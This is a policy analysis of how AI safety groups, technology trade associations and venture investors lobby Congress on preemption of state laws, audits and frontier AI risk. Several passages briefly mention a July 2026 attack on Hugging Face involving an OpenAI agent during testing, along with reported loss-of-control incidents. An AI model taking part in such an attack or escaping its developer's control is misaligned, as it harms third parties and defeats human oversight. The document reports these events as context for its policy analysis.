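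These precedents help a legislative assistant with little technical knowledge, who can see roughly what an audit or a customer check involves. Some carry over to AI better than others. Cloud companies can identify their customers much as banks do. Auditing is harder, because accountants compare a company's books with agreed standards, while AI auditors still lack reliable ways to test many safety claims. Export controls that work for nuclear equipment are less useful once someone has copied a model's weights. Carson acknowledged that every industry needs its own rules and argued only that "the regulatory toolkit of government is adaptable". But Axios pointed out that US lawmakers had never passed comprehensive regulation of software or digital platforms, the closest comparison.

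Americans for Responsible Innovation says it works on "current harms, national security concerns, and emerging risks". Its national security work has often focused on China. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) asked senators to keep the GAIN AI Act, which it called "pragmatic" and "pro-innovation", in the annual defence bill. The act would make sellers of advanced chips serve American customers before selling to countries such as China. The conservative think tank American Compass joined the request, according to MacKenzie's announcement for the group, *ARI, American Compass Urge Senate to Keep GAIN AI Act in NDAA*. In its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that Chinese companies such as iFlytek had used cloud services to reach Nvidia chips they could not legally buy.

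### The coalition for an AI Safety Institute

ARI's early coalitions concerned NIST. In April 2024, ARI, The Software Alliance, the Center for AI Safety and two other groups asked Congress to fund the agency's AI work, and more than 80 organisations signed the request (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). ARI then turned to the AI Safety Institute, a body inside NIST that evaluated models and worked on standards. The Biden administration had set up the institute without a dedicated law, so a later president could close it.

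On 21 October 2024, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies, and Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the leaders of both parties to put the AI Safety Institute into law before the end of the year. Their coalition had more than 60 companies, non-profits and universities, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute* (2024). Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Palantir signed alongside Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy.

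The signatories wrote about innovation, competitiveness, national security and American influence over standards. They used the word "risk" once, as a verb, when they warned that the United States might "risk letting other countries write the rules". They asked for testing before deployment but did not explain what could go wrong without it.

Companies and safety groups had different reasons to sign. Companies would gain some certainty about NIST's role without facing a new regulator, since NIST has no regulatory power. Safety groups would get a permanent government body able to test frontier models. Even the Center for AI Policy, whose own bill that year included permits and prison sentences, could support this as a first step.

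Committees in both chambers had approved bipartisan bills, but by June 2026 Congress had still not established the institute in law. According to Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, a House discussion draft that month would have put its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, into law for three years. The coalition had shown members that the largest companies did not object, but that was apparently not enough to make the bill a priority for anyone who controlled the calendar.

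### Carson's comparison with Section 230

Carson made the group's case against preemption on 18 March 2026, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on the thirtieth anniversary of Section 230, the part of a 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The victim of a false and damaging review, for example, can sue the writer but generally not the site.

Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, defended the part of the law that protects platforms when they remove content in good faith. He considered it a reasonable response by Congress to a court that had penalised a platform for moderating its users. He objected to the broader immunity for users' content and gave two accounts of how it went wrong. One is that Congress never needed it, because courts could have worked out fair rules case by case. The other is that the law was defensible until a federal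 appeals court stretched it in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Before then, a distributor that knew about harmful material and did nothing could be liable. The court ended that rule for online platforms, and later decisions extended the immunity to product design and to the algorithms that promote content.

Carson argued that Section 230 does not cover a chatbot's answers, because the company that trains and deploys the model helps create them. He still wanted Congress to pass a bill from Senators Hawley and Durbin that would make this explicit, in case courts read Section 230 too broadly again.

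Second, he concluded that preemption without federal rules would repeat the original mistake. He called Section 230 a "meta-law", a law that decides who will govern an industry but not how. When Congress passed it, 7 percent of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist. The companies that grew under its protection later became powerful enough to defend it. Courts had no chance to develop rules on platform liability, and Congress could not easily change the law.

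Carson left open the possibility of preemption but said it must come with a real federal framework. That framework could include liability standards that agencies update, mandatory insurance priced by a system's capability and risk, and a market for independent audits. Companies would have a reason to accept audits because passing them could bring government contracts and some legal protection.

The comparison with Section 230 is weakest on which claims preemption would remove, because Section 230 blocks many lawsuits outright, while a preemption law might still allow ordinary negligence or fraud claims. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) supported preempting only certain AI-specific state laws. The same letter, which also appears as Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026),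 said existing laws would continue to apply. Carson's warning that preemption would keep plaintiffs out of court does not fit that proposal.

The coalition also wanted preemption to be temporary, while Section 230 has no expiry date. That partly answers Carson's point about permanence, but Congress can renew a temporary law. For example, the June 2026 House draft, which limited preemption to three years, would also have extended a 2015 cybersecurity law through 2035.

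Carson's argument is stronger on how courts might stretch a narrow text. The House draft would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the "development" of a model, but not laws on its use. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from a broad coalition, argued that this distinction would break down. If a state forbids a chatbot to explain how to build a bioweapon, the developer has to train the model to refuse, and could then claim that the law regulates development. A state attorney general with a small budget might drop the case before any court decided the point. This is a prediction, but the process is much like the one in *Zeran*.

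Reason (2025) reported that two lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, against Character Technologies and OpenAI, could clarify whether AI companies owe their users a duty of care. Demand Progress noted that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle suits of this kind. Settlements compensate families but do not set a precedent. Reason also noted that the First Amendment currently protects social media platforms from such a duty over the speech their algorithms promote, so families might have lost many of their cases even without Section 230.

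The comparison has little to do with catastrophic risk. Lawsuits and insurance work best when the victim survives to make a claim and the company can pay, and neither may be true after a pandemic or a loss of control over AI. Carson mentioned neither danger, and the victims he described were families and teenagers. He gave senators a good reason to preserve the right to sue, but said almost nothing about why frontier AI might need different rules from social media.

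### Encode's route to frontier risk

Encode began with nearer harms and came to frontier risk later. Sneha Revanur was 15 when she launched it in July 2020 to campaign against a California ballot measure on algorithms in the justice system, according to the group, then called Encode Justice. The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* reported that the measure concerned bail and that critics considered the algorithm racially biased. By June 2024 Encode had more than 1,000 student members, and its ally EFF (2024) listed algorithmic bias, misinformation and democratic erosion among Encode's concerns.

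Revanur explained her change of mind in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. In 2020 she thought the main danger was that people would trust AI systems that were not good enough. Friends tried to persuade her that powerful AI was coming, with little success. Then ChatGPT came out in her first year at university, and using language models every day convinced her that she had underestimated them. She now thinks society is badly unprepared for what AI will be able to do.

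Encode also stopped relying on student volunteers. They could generate calls to members of Congress, but Revanur found it hard to turn those calls into laws, and she did not think she could honestly claim to speak for the public. The group now has a small professional staff, mostly in Washington, and brings in organisations with their own members and opinions. Green-Lowe was still trying to build a student constituency for the Center for AI Policy in 2025, and Encode's experience is a reason to doubt his plan would have worked.

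Encode's federal work has mixed familiar harms with frontier safety. Its *What We Do* describes a Capitol Hill event where Senators Cruz, Durbin and Klobuchar appeared with Francesca Mani, a victim of deepfake imagery, in support of bills including the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act became law and made deepfake pornography a federal crime. Encode also led a coalition behind a provision on AI and nuclear weapons in the 2025 defence bill that requires a deliberate act by the president for any launch. The provision concerns human control of machines, but a member of Congress could support it without accepting any claims about superintelligence.

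On its website, Encode claims credit for other successes, including language in a Senate spending report that directs the Pentagon's research agency to prioritise work on AI reliability and on understanding how models reach their answers. Encode and ARI also supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Many other organisations worked on these measures.

Revanur said Encode deliberately begins by asking lawmakers to require every developer to do something that a few already do voluntarily. California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, followed this pattern after the governor vetoed the more ambitious SB 1047. Encode had to give up independent audits to get SB 53 passed, but Illinois included them in its own law in 2026, so in this case a modest law did not prevent a stronger one. Revanur conceded that the political climate had also shifted by the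 time SB 53 passed, so Encode's approach only partly explains its passage.

### What Republican and Democratic offices hear

In public, the two groups mostly send both parties the same text but vary the examples and the messengers. During the 2025 fight over a moratorium on state AI laws, for example, Encode (2025) and three partners led more than 140 organisations in a letter that asked senators to preserve those laws, largely to protect children. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, shared the letter and wrote about students whose classmates had suffered AI-generated sexual abuse. Days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

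Encode also publicised a letter from 260 state legislators making the same argument. The letter, led by a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota, mentioned children, patients and elderly victims of scams. Encode and ARI were among the groups that organised it, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Republican offices could oppose the moratorium as an attack on states' rights, and Democratic offices as a favour to large technology companies.

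Revanur described the resulting alliance as "strange bedfellows". It included conservatives worried about the family, mothers whose children had died after using AI companions, singers in Nashville and actors in Hollywood. Her colleague Adam Billen runs monthly calls to coordinate hundreds of allies. ARI chooses its messengers in a similar way, working with American Compass on chips. In June 2026, ARI advertised in Massachusetts to press Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

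None of this shows what the groups' lobbyists say in private meetings, where they could stress China to one office and corporate power to the next. But the groups have published both arguments, so an office that heard only one could easily find the other.

Disagreement about loss of control may divide the alliance more than partisanship does. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, told 80,000 Hours that people worried about extinction are "more at home on the political right". He thinks progressive critics of AI distrust technology companies too much to believe those companies are about to build anything so powerful. Encode's coalition could avoid this disagreement while it was only opposing the moratorium. Revanur said a common enemy is easier to organise around than a common proposal.

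### The letter of 16 September 2026

By September 2026 the allies had a common proposal. Twenty organisations and five individuals signed the letter to the Senate that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published after the Hugging Face attack and a summer of other incidents involving AI agents. They wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and accused companies of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Encode, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies signed, as did the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction for many years.

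The signatories first demanded that government set binding, enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. This went further than the June House draft, which required large developers to publish safety frameworks but let each choose its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The signatories argued that companies had repeatedly released products that endangered users and could not be trusted to write the rules. They overstated the case in claiming that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do, since OpenAI had disclosed its agent's part in the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI chose to disclose this, which supports their argument against relying on companies. The letter did not specify which agency would write the standards, which models they would cover or what the penalties would be. The Center for AI Policy's bill had specified all three,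 which gave opponents much more to attack.

The signatories also wanted mandatory, independent evaluations of models and of how companies develop them. In the letter, they welcomed leading developers' recent voluntary commitments to transparency but considered them too easy for companies to limit. Congress was already close to this demand. The June draft would have required private audits twice a year, and Illinois had its own audit law. But a developer can pass an audit by following a weak safety plan, so this demand depends on the first one, for binding standards, to give auditors something better to check against. The signatories did not specify what should happen when a model fails, so it is unclear whether they wanted the government to be able to block a release.

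On preemption, they asked Congress to set a strong floor. Carson had already called the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor into a ceiling. He had taken a softer position in his March testimony, treating a good federal framework as a condition for preemption. Revanur had likewise suggested that opponents of preemption might negotiate if Congress offered something stronger than the state laws.

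Insisting on the third demand could lose the coalition the other two. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed its sweeping preemption. Fortune's opinion article *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argued that Washington was wasting political capital on federalism when oversight of advanced AI had broader support. By then the FRONTIER Act had narrowed preemption mainly to catastrophic-risk reporting and safety audits, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*. Someone worried chiefly about catastrophe might give up state rules in those areas if the federal rules were strong enough. A children's group would gain little from that exchange, so a coalition that needs the support of both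 will find it harder to compromise.

ARI, Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI and Public Knowledge signed both this letter and the one of October 2024. In 2024 they wrote alongside the largest developers about innovation and asked for a testing institute without regulatory power. No AI developer signed in 2026. The order of subjects also changed, and the new letter began with frontier risk and left safety requirements for children's chatbots to a closing list of other measures that deserved attention.

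Part of the difference comes from the choice of partners, since ITI would hardly have co-signed a warning about existential risk in 2024. ARI had also touched on the subject by September 2025, when MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, described a bill that would require testing for loss of control before deployment. But in a June 2026 statement on the House draft, Carson spoke of "emerging AI harms" and of families and communities. The much blunter wording came after the July attack, which had made the claim easier to defend.

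### Breadth and openness about loss of control

The Demand Progress letter of June 2026 shows how much wider a coalition can be when it leaves out loss of control. It covered sexualised chatbots, biased hiring and bioweapons, and had more than 100 signatories, including unions, parents' groups and musicians. Neither ARI nor Encode signed it. Eight of its signatories, including Common Cause and Public Citizen, later signed the September letter. Some organisations that work mainly on elections or consumer protection evidently accepted the phrase "plausibly existential", which counts against a broad reading of Ball's claim. But the two letters had different organisers and requests, so the fall from more than 100 names to 20 is a poor measure of how many signatories the phrase deterred.

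Opponents can fairly point out that some of the groups' appeals gave little sign of their larger concern. The published excerpts from Encode's 2025 letter focus on children and do not mention AI escaping control, although Revanur has since described existential risk as central to her work. But the charge of using children as cover does not fit her history, because she campaigned on algorithmic harms for years before she took extinction seriously. Encode also now warns on its website that AI could "entirely escape human control".

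ARI has a weaker defence. The subject of the March hearing explains why Carson spoke about liability, but he could have told senators in one sentence that the technology might also cause a catastrophe. The group's language in September would have surprised a staffer who knew it only from that testimony and the 2024 letter.

Breadth can also lead an office to work on the wrong problem. Audits and whistleblower protection can reduce both ordinary and catastrophic harms, while a law against deepfake pornography does almost nothing about loss of control. An office that helps pass such a law may reasonably feel it has dealt with AI. Encode helped pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, but more than a year later the federal body that tests frontier models still had no statutory protection.

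## What NetChoice and other trade associations tell Congress

Trade associations also talk to Congress mainly about everyday uses of AI, but they draw different conclusions from Encode and ARI. They argue that existing law already covers most harms, that state legislatures are making compliance harder, and that Congress should set a single national standard. NetChoice makes this case most bluntly. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) claims that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion. TechNet, a network of technology executives, talks more readily about safeguards.

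NetChoice represents large internet companies and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which it named as a member in comments to the Federal Trade Commission (NetChoice, 2026). CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, among others, according to CFO Dive. The two memberships overlap, and both include companies that build large general-purpose models. NetChoice's statements to Congress tend to be only a few paragraphs long. It explains its reasoning more fully in letters to governors and comments to federal agencies.

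### Existing law and "demonstrable harms"

In *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation*, a statement for a House hearing in May 2025, NetChoice asked Congress to restrict "real, demonstrable harms by criminals abusing these important tools". Zach Lilly, who works on state and federal affairs for NetChoice, wanted protection against "real harm, not hypothetical fears". NetChoice's premise is that AI is a tool and that government should punish people who misuse it.

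NetChoice's director of policy, Hedger (2025), told the White House science office in *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* that the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act already forbid biased decisions about jobs, loans and housing, whatever technology a company uses. In its FTC comments, NetChoice also cited Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. CCIA (2025) likewise told the White House that existing law can cover most aspects of AI.

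This is a good argument against a new law on lending software, but it is much weaker against a rule aimed only at frontier developers, because none of these statutes requires a company to find out whether its model can help someone make a bioweapon. Section 5 might apply to a developer that lied to customers about its safety testing, but it would be harder to apply to one that did no testing and made no claims.

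The associations object to regulating models before deployment. In May 2025 NetChoice, CCIA, The Software Alliance and others wrote to New York's legislative leaders to criticise the "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime" in the RAISE Act, a frontier safety bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025). Safety groups want that kind of regime because a lawsuit after a pandemic would come too late. The two sides disagree more about timing than about which statutes apply.

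They also disagree about who should be responsible. *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025) objects that the RAISE Act would wrongly hold developers liable. NetChoice's FTC comments explain the reasoning with the example of a start-up that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model. The start-up chooses the model, writes its instructions and designs the interface, and the developer may never learn that the assistant exists. NetChoice argues that no company should be responsible for decisions outside its knowledge and control, so the developer should not have to warn the assistant's users.

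That standard works well for consumer warnings, but it also supports some duties on frontier developers, which can test their own models before release and secure their own computers. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 happened during a test that OpenAI was running itself, with no start-up in between.

In his October 2025 comments for NetChoice, Hedger also asked the White House to review and possibly replace Biden-era federal work on frontier safety. This work included NIST guidelines for red-teaming (having testers try to make a system misbehave) and for managing the safety of powerful general-purpose models, along with Energy Department facilities for evaluating AI. He worried that states and foreign governments would copy such policies even if Washington stopped using them. He also wanted to rescind and revise the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in 2023, which some congressional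 offices may rely on alongside existing law, although he found plenty of sound ideas in them.

### How many state laws concern frontier AI

The associations most often argue that companies cannot cope with 50 different sets of rules. NetChoice told Congress in May 2025 that states had proposed more than 1,000 bills "to regulate American AI development" that year, and that this "massive patchwork" would hold the country back against China. NetChoice and CCIA (2025) welcomed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In November 2025 CCIA counted 1,134 such bills introduced and 131 enacted.

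Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the bills behind the headline number in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* and reported that roughly 40 percent were not really about AI. Of the rest, about 90 percent imposed no specific requirements on AI developers, and some even helped the industry. About 80 percent of state bills never become law. Adler wrote that he would be surprised if more than about 40 proposals a year mattered for frontier development.

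Adler's figures are estimates by someone who sympathises with safety rules, but critics of the moratorium could also quote Dean Ball, a White House official. Consumer Federation of America (2025) noted that Ball had counted only a few dozen of the bills as substantive regulation. *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, also disputes the administration's description of states heading in 50 different directions.

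Counts of enacted state AI laws vary by source. For 2025, CCIA has given both 131 and 200. The Transparency Coalition, which favours regulation, counted just over 70 by late November. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 for the full year, and *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reported another 109 by 1 July 2026. Many of the newer laws concern companion chatbots, health insurers' use of AI and similar consumer issues.

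Brennen found that only two states, California and New York, enacted safety laws for frontier developers in 2025. Those two laws make up just over 1 percent of his total for that year. CCIA's count of 131 could not have included either, because its data ended on 10 July 2025. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 that September, and Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December. Illinois followed in 2026, and Connecticut adopted only a protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies. CCIA's 2025 guide, *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence*, sorts state AI bills into six types, one of which concerns advanced models. The others cover chatbots, watermarks, deepfakes, people's likenesses and study groups.

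The frontier laws also resemble each other. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared six state bills with European and voluntary rules in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Four duties appeared throughout:

- write a safety framework and keep to it
- publish the framework, with sensitive parts removed if necessary
- assess the model's dangerous capabilities
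- take measures to reduce the risks

The comparison also found that the strictest proposals had failed, while those close to existing industry practice had become law.

Some differences remain. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is. Illinois requires independent audits every year, and the other two do not. NetChoice (2026) cited such a difference in June, when it asked Governor Pritzker to veto the Illinois bill or at least strike one provision. Supporters had said the bill was in line with California and New York, which NetChoice called misleading. NetChoice was right that Illinois had gone further, but a large developer could arrange one yearly audit and follow the shortest reporting deadline everywhere. For frontier laws, the patchwork argument is mostly a warning about what other states might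 add later.

Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), the coalition letter that NetChoice and CCIA signed in January, contains a better argument for preemption. The signatories warned that a few states could set national standards in practice, because AI systems operate across state borders. A developer that sells everywhere will probably build its safety programme around the strictest state's rules, so Californian legislators end up making rules for customers in Ohio, who never voted for them. This objection is fair and applies more to frontier models than to most products. It also weakens the claim about 50 separate rulebooks, because a company that follows the strictest rules everywhere has only one rulebook.

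At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave an example from online safety of rules that are hard to combine. Some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress could match the strongest state protections, and that courts could still set aside a state rule that directly conflicted with federal law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed broad preemption but thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Under his approach, states would keep most of the laws the associations count, and Congress would handle the few that concern frontier AI.

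In its comments to the FTC, NetChoice asked the commission to report to Congress on which state mandates conflict and what they cost developers, and to recommend an explicit preemption clause. A list of actual conflicts would be far more useful to a congressional office than another count of bills.

### Small firms

The associations usually present small companies as the main victims of state rules. In the January letter, they argued that large firms may be able to absorb the cost of complying with many laws, while new competitors cannot. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cited a finding that 65 percent of small businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. That finding covers small businesses of every kind, most of which use AI and would never train a frontier model.

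Hedger's main figures come from Europe. He told the White House that compliance accounts for 45 percent of European start-ups' technology costs and that nearly two-thirds of them are delaying AI plans because of regulatory uncertainty. Amazon Web Services, whose parent company is a NetChoice member, published that research with the consultancy Strand Partners. The figures also give little support to the argument for a uniform American law. The European Union's AI Act is a single law for the whole bloc, so if European start-ups are struggling with it, the cause is how burdensome its rules are, and a uniform American law could be just as burdensome.

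Rules for frontier developers mostly exclude small companies. According to CSIS, American frontier bills generally apply above a high threshold for training computation, often combined with the developer's revenue or computing costs. A start-up might still pay indirectly if a developer raised its prices to cover audits. The associations could argue this, but they would need evidence of how much an audit adds to the price of using a model.

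CCIA's state guide also criticised SB 53's focus on large developers as inappropriate, arguing that small companies can also create powerful models that pose safety risks. The point about risk is reasonable, but extending the law to small companies would put them under the kind of burden that CCIA and NetChoice warn Congress about.

### The First Amendment

NetChoice has argued in court for years that technology regulation can violate freedom of speech. It relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws on social media. In its FTC comments, NetChoice reads the decision as protecting the ranking, filtering and refining of expressive material, and it applies the same reasoning to choices about what an AI model produces. If courts agree, the government will need a strong justification for any rule about the content of a model's answers. Because the case concerned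 social media platforms, it is still uncertain how far the decision covers language models.

NetChoice uses this argument against both parties. It told Connecticut legislators that their bill's limits on AI companions would dictate the content of speech. It also warned the FTC, under an administration whose AI policy it supports, against judging companies by the "ideological objectives" of their models. In its release *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, it objected that the frontier AI bill "compels speech".

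Most duties on frontier AI developers, such as testing a system for dangerous abilities, protecting its weights from theft and reporting accidents to a regulator, mainly concern conduct and have little to do with what a model may output. Requiring a company to publish a safety framework does force it to speak, so NetChoice has an argument against that requirement. But governments make drug companies print side effects, and leading AI developers already publish such frameworks.

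A stronger law, such as a permit system like the Center for AI Policy's, would face the Cato Institute's objection about prior restraint. A law requiring models to refuse certain requests might face it too. NetChoice defends companies that choose to build in such refusals, and it asked the FTC to protect them from claims that a refusal is deceptive. If the government required refusals instead, a court would probably look closely at how narrowly legislators had written the law.

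### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, published the estimate in November 2025, when Congress was considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) adds savings on government contracts to extra tax revenue over the ten years to 2035. Wagener had estimated a total of up to $269 billion six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

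| Step | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal spending on professional services, ten years | $1.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Increase in AI adoption from preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra economic output, ten years | $1.2 trillion | about $3.2 trillion |
| Share collected as federal revenue | 17% | 17.3% |
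| Extra revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

Wagener based his estimate for contracts on the $126 billion that the government paid professional services firms in fiscal year 2024. CCIA's own research had found that workers who use AI tools become 15 percent more productive. He assumed that uniform rules would increase adoption by 20 percent, and multiplied the two percentages to get a 3 percent saving.

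He gave no source for the 20 percent. His multiplication is correct only if an extra 20 workers in every 100 start using AI. If 40 in 100 would have used it anyway, a 20 percent increase adds eight more, and the saving falls to about $16 billion. He also assumed that competition would force contractors to pass the whole saving on to the government.

The tax revenue matters far more. Wagener used the most cautious of four forecasts, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), an analysis for the Penn Wharton Budget Model. Arnon estimated that AI would raise US economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035, which Wagener converted to about $660 billion in that year. He worked out the extra output for each year from 2026, counted 17.3 percent of it as federal revenue and added up the results.

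But Arnon was comparing an economy that has generative AI with one that does not, and Wagener used the entire difference as the benefit of preemption. His $561 billion is therefore correct only if AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years while state laws remained in force. Wagener himself wrote only that adoption would "likely slow significantly". If state laws reduced AI's economic benefit by a tenth, and the rest of his method stayed the same, preemption would bring in about $56 billion. If they reduced it by a quarter, the figure would be about $140 billion.

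Arnon also published a "very preliminary" estimate that AI as a whole would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035. CCIA thus credited preemption alone with 50 percent more than its main source expected from all of AI, although deficits and revenue are different measures. Arnon acknowledged that his model leaves out new products and AI's effect on innovation, so the true gains could be larger. Even if they are, Congress would still not know how much of them depends on preemption.

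CCIA's figures also contain a smaller error in timing, which makes them too high in the early years even as estimates of AI's total effect. Wagener spread the growth evenly, at about 0.15 percent of output a year, but Arnon expected AI to add 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025 and 0.09 in 2027, before a peak in the early 2030s.

Wagener's revenue estimate nearly tripled from $269 billion because he changed his method, even though he lowered his figure for workers' productivity. In May he had added the same $120 billion to the economy each year, but in November he let the gains accumulate. Accumulating them is more realistic, but he still attributed all of them to preemption.

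Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that the savings estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA's members would also benefit from the policy. Wagener wanted Congress to count the savings when it calculates the cost of legislation, and suggested that they could pay for a $2,500 cheque to every adult citizen. An office that accepted this could spend money that might never arrive. The estimate also combines all state AI laws, so it doesn't show how much preempting the three frontier laws would save.

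### Where the associations differ

NetChoice, CCIA and the Consumer Technology Association signed the January letter for temporary preemption, but TechNet did not. NetChoice called the June 2026 House discussion draft "a great start". NetChoice's Hedger praised the national standard, which would limit state law, and the decision to punish people who abuse AI rather than hold developers liable. He wanted changes to the mandatory audits, which he called an "aggressive auditing regime", and to data-sharing requirements that he feared would expose trade secrets.

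TechNet responded less warmly to the same draft but objected to no part of it. Its president, Linda Moore, said that Americans "rightly want confidence" that companies develop AI responsibly. She hoped the draft would advance the debate on national rules and avoid conflicting state ones. When the sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July, TechNet called for "a federal framework for evaluating national security risks" and welcomed the continuing conversation. Moore endorsed neither text and committed TechNet to very little, but she accepted that government should have some role in evaluating frontier models, which NetChoice did not do in its statement on the June draft.

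A search found no NetChoice statement on the FRONTIER Act. Its June comments suggest it would like the new bill less, since the sponsors kept audits and narrowed the preemption. CCIA's position is also unclear. Broadband Breakfast reported that CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Representative Trahan's office quoted praising the bill, though this does not mean CCIA opposes it.

CCIA has emphasized technical standards more. In March, CCIA (2026) supported a bipartisan Senate bill that would have NIST and other agencies work with companies to promote AI guidelines. At the December panel, Schruers said lawmakers should first decide what an AI audit would measure, and suggested using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Safety researchers share his concern about the lack of agreed tests. But agreeing on standards can take years, so an office should ask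 what developers would have to do in the meantime.

Schruers also said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was a harmonised national approach. Two weeks earlier, Trahan had proposed floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum that states can exceed. A floor cannot guarantee the uniformity Schruers wanted unless Congress sets it high enough that states see no reason to go further.

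### What NetChoice says about loss of control

NetChoice says almost nothing about loss of control. In its 2025 hearing statement, it dismissed "hypothetical fears" without identifying them. When it reacted to the June 2026 draft, it did not mention catastrophic risk, although the draft contained rules on it. In its FTC comments of 31 July 2026, it discussed severe harms such as cyberattacks and dangerous materials, but only as things a user might ask a model to help with. It did not consider a system that acts against its developer's intentions.

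NetChoice came closer to addressing frontier AI risk in 2024, when it campaigned against California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely. Its article *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership* warned that the bill would cripple the state's future in AI. NetChoice also commented that year on a federal draft about the misuse of AI models.

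NetChoice may not answer the argument that AI could escape human control because its members disagree about the danger. It notes that its FTC comments do not necessarily represent all of them. Or it may see no advantage in debating a risk that it wants Congress to treat as speculative. Staff who hear from the group learn why it opposes certain rules, but not how it would respond to that argument. CCIA and TechNet do not answer it either, though CCIA refers to "safety risks" and TechNet to national security.

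The July attack should have been difficult for NetChoice to ignore because it was a demonstrable harm with no criminal behind it. NetChoice's comments to the FTC appeared later that month and do not mention it. But they are weak evidence about whether the group changed its message, because the commission had asked about deceptive AI output and NetChoice may have discussed the attack elsewhere.

CCIA's tone did change. In October 2025 it stressed how much existing law could cover. At the December 2026 panel, according to Keith, Schruers and the other speakers agreed that AI needs greater oversight. The attack may explain the change, but the panel also followed an election that gave Democrats a majority in the next House, which may explain it equally well.

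## What venture capital firms and accelerationists tell Congress

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants a single national standard for AI, as the trade associations do. But it claims to speak for start-ups, and its outline of a federal AI law covers some catastrophic risks. Accelerationists often support the same measures for less commercial reasons.

### "Little Tech" and access to Republican aides

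In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) used "Little Tech" to mean technology start-ups, as opposed to large established companies. They described a cycle in which a start-up becomes dominant and then seeks regulatory capture, meaning laws that protect it from new competitors. They argued that start-ups lose fights over such laws partly because they don't show up in Washington the way big companies do. They said their firm would therefore support politicians who backed start-ups, oppose those who didn't and work with the undecided, regardless of party.

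In recommendations for the White House's AI action plan, a16z claimed that all the recent cutting-edge AI products had come from start-ups. That can be true only if start-ups include OpenAI and Anthropic, the kind of companies that frontier bills target. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), a16z is the richest venture capital firm in Silicon Valley and has invested billions of dollars in AI companies. It also funds the super PAC Leading the Future alongside OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Through its investments, a16z knows directly what rules cost young companies, but it also has a financial reason to emphasise those costs.

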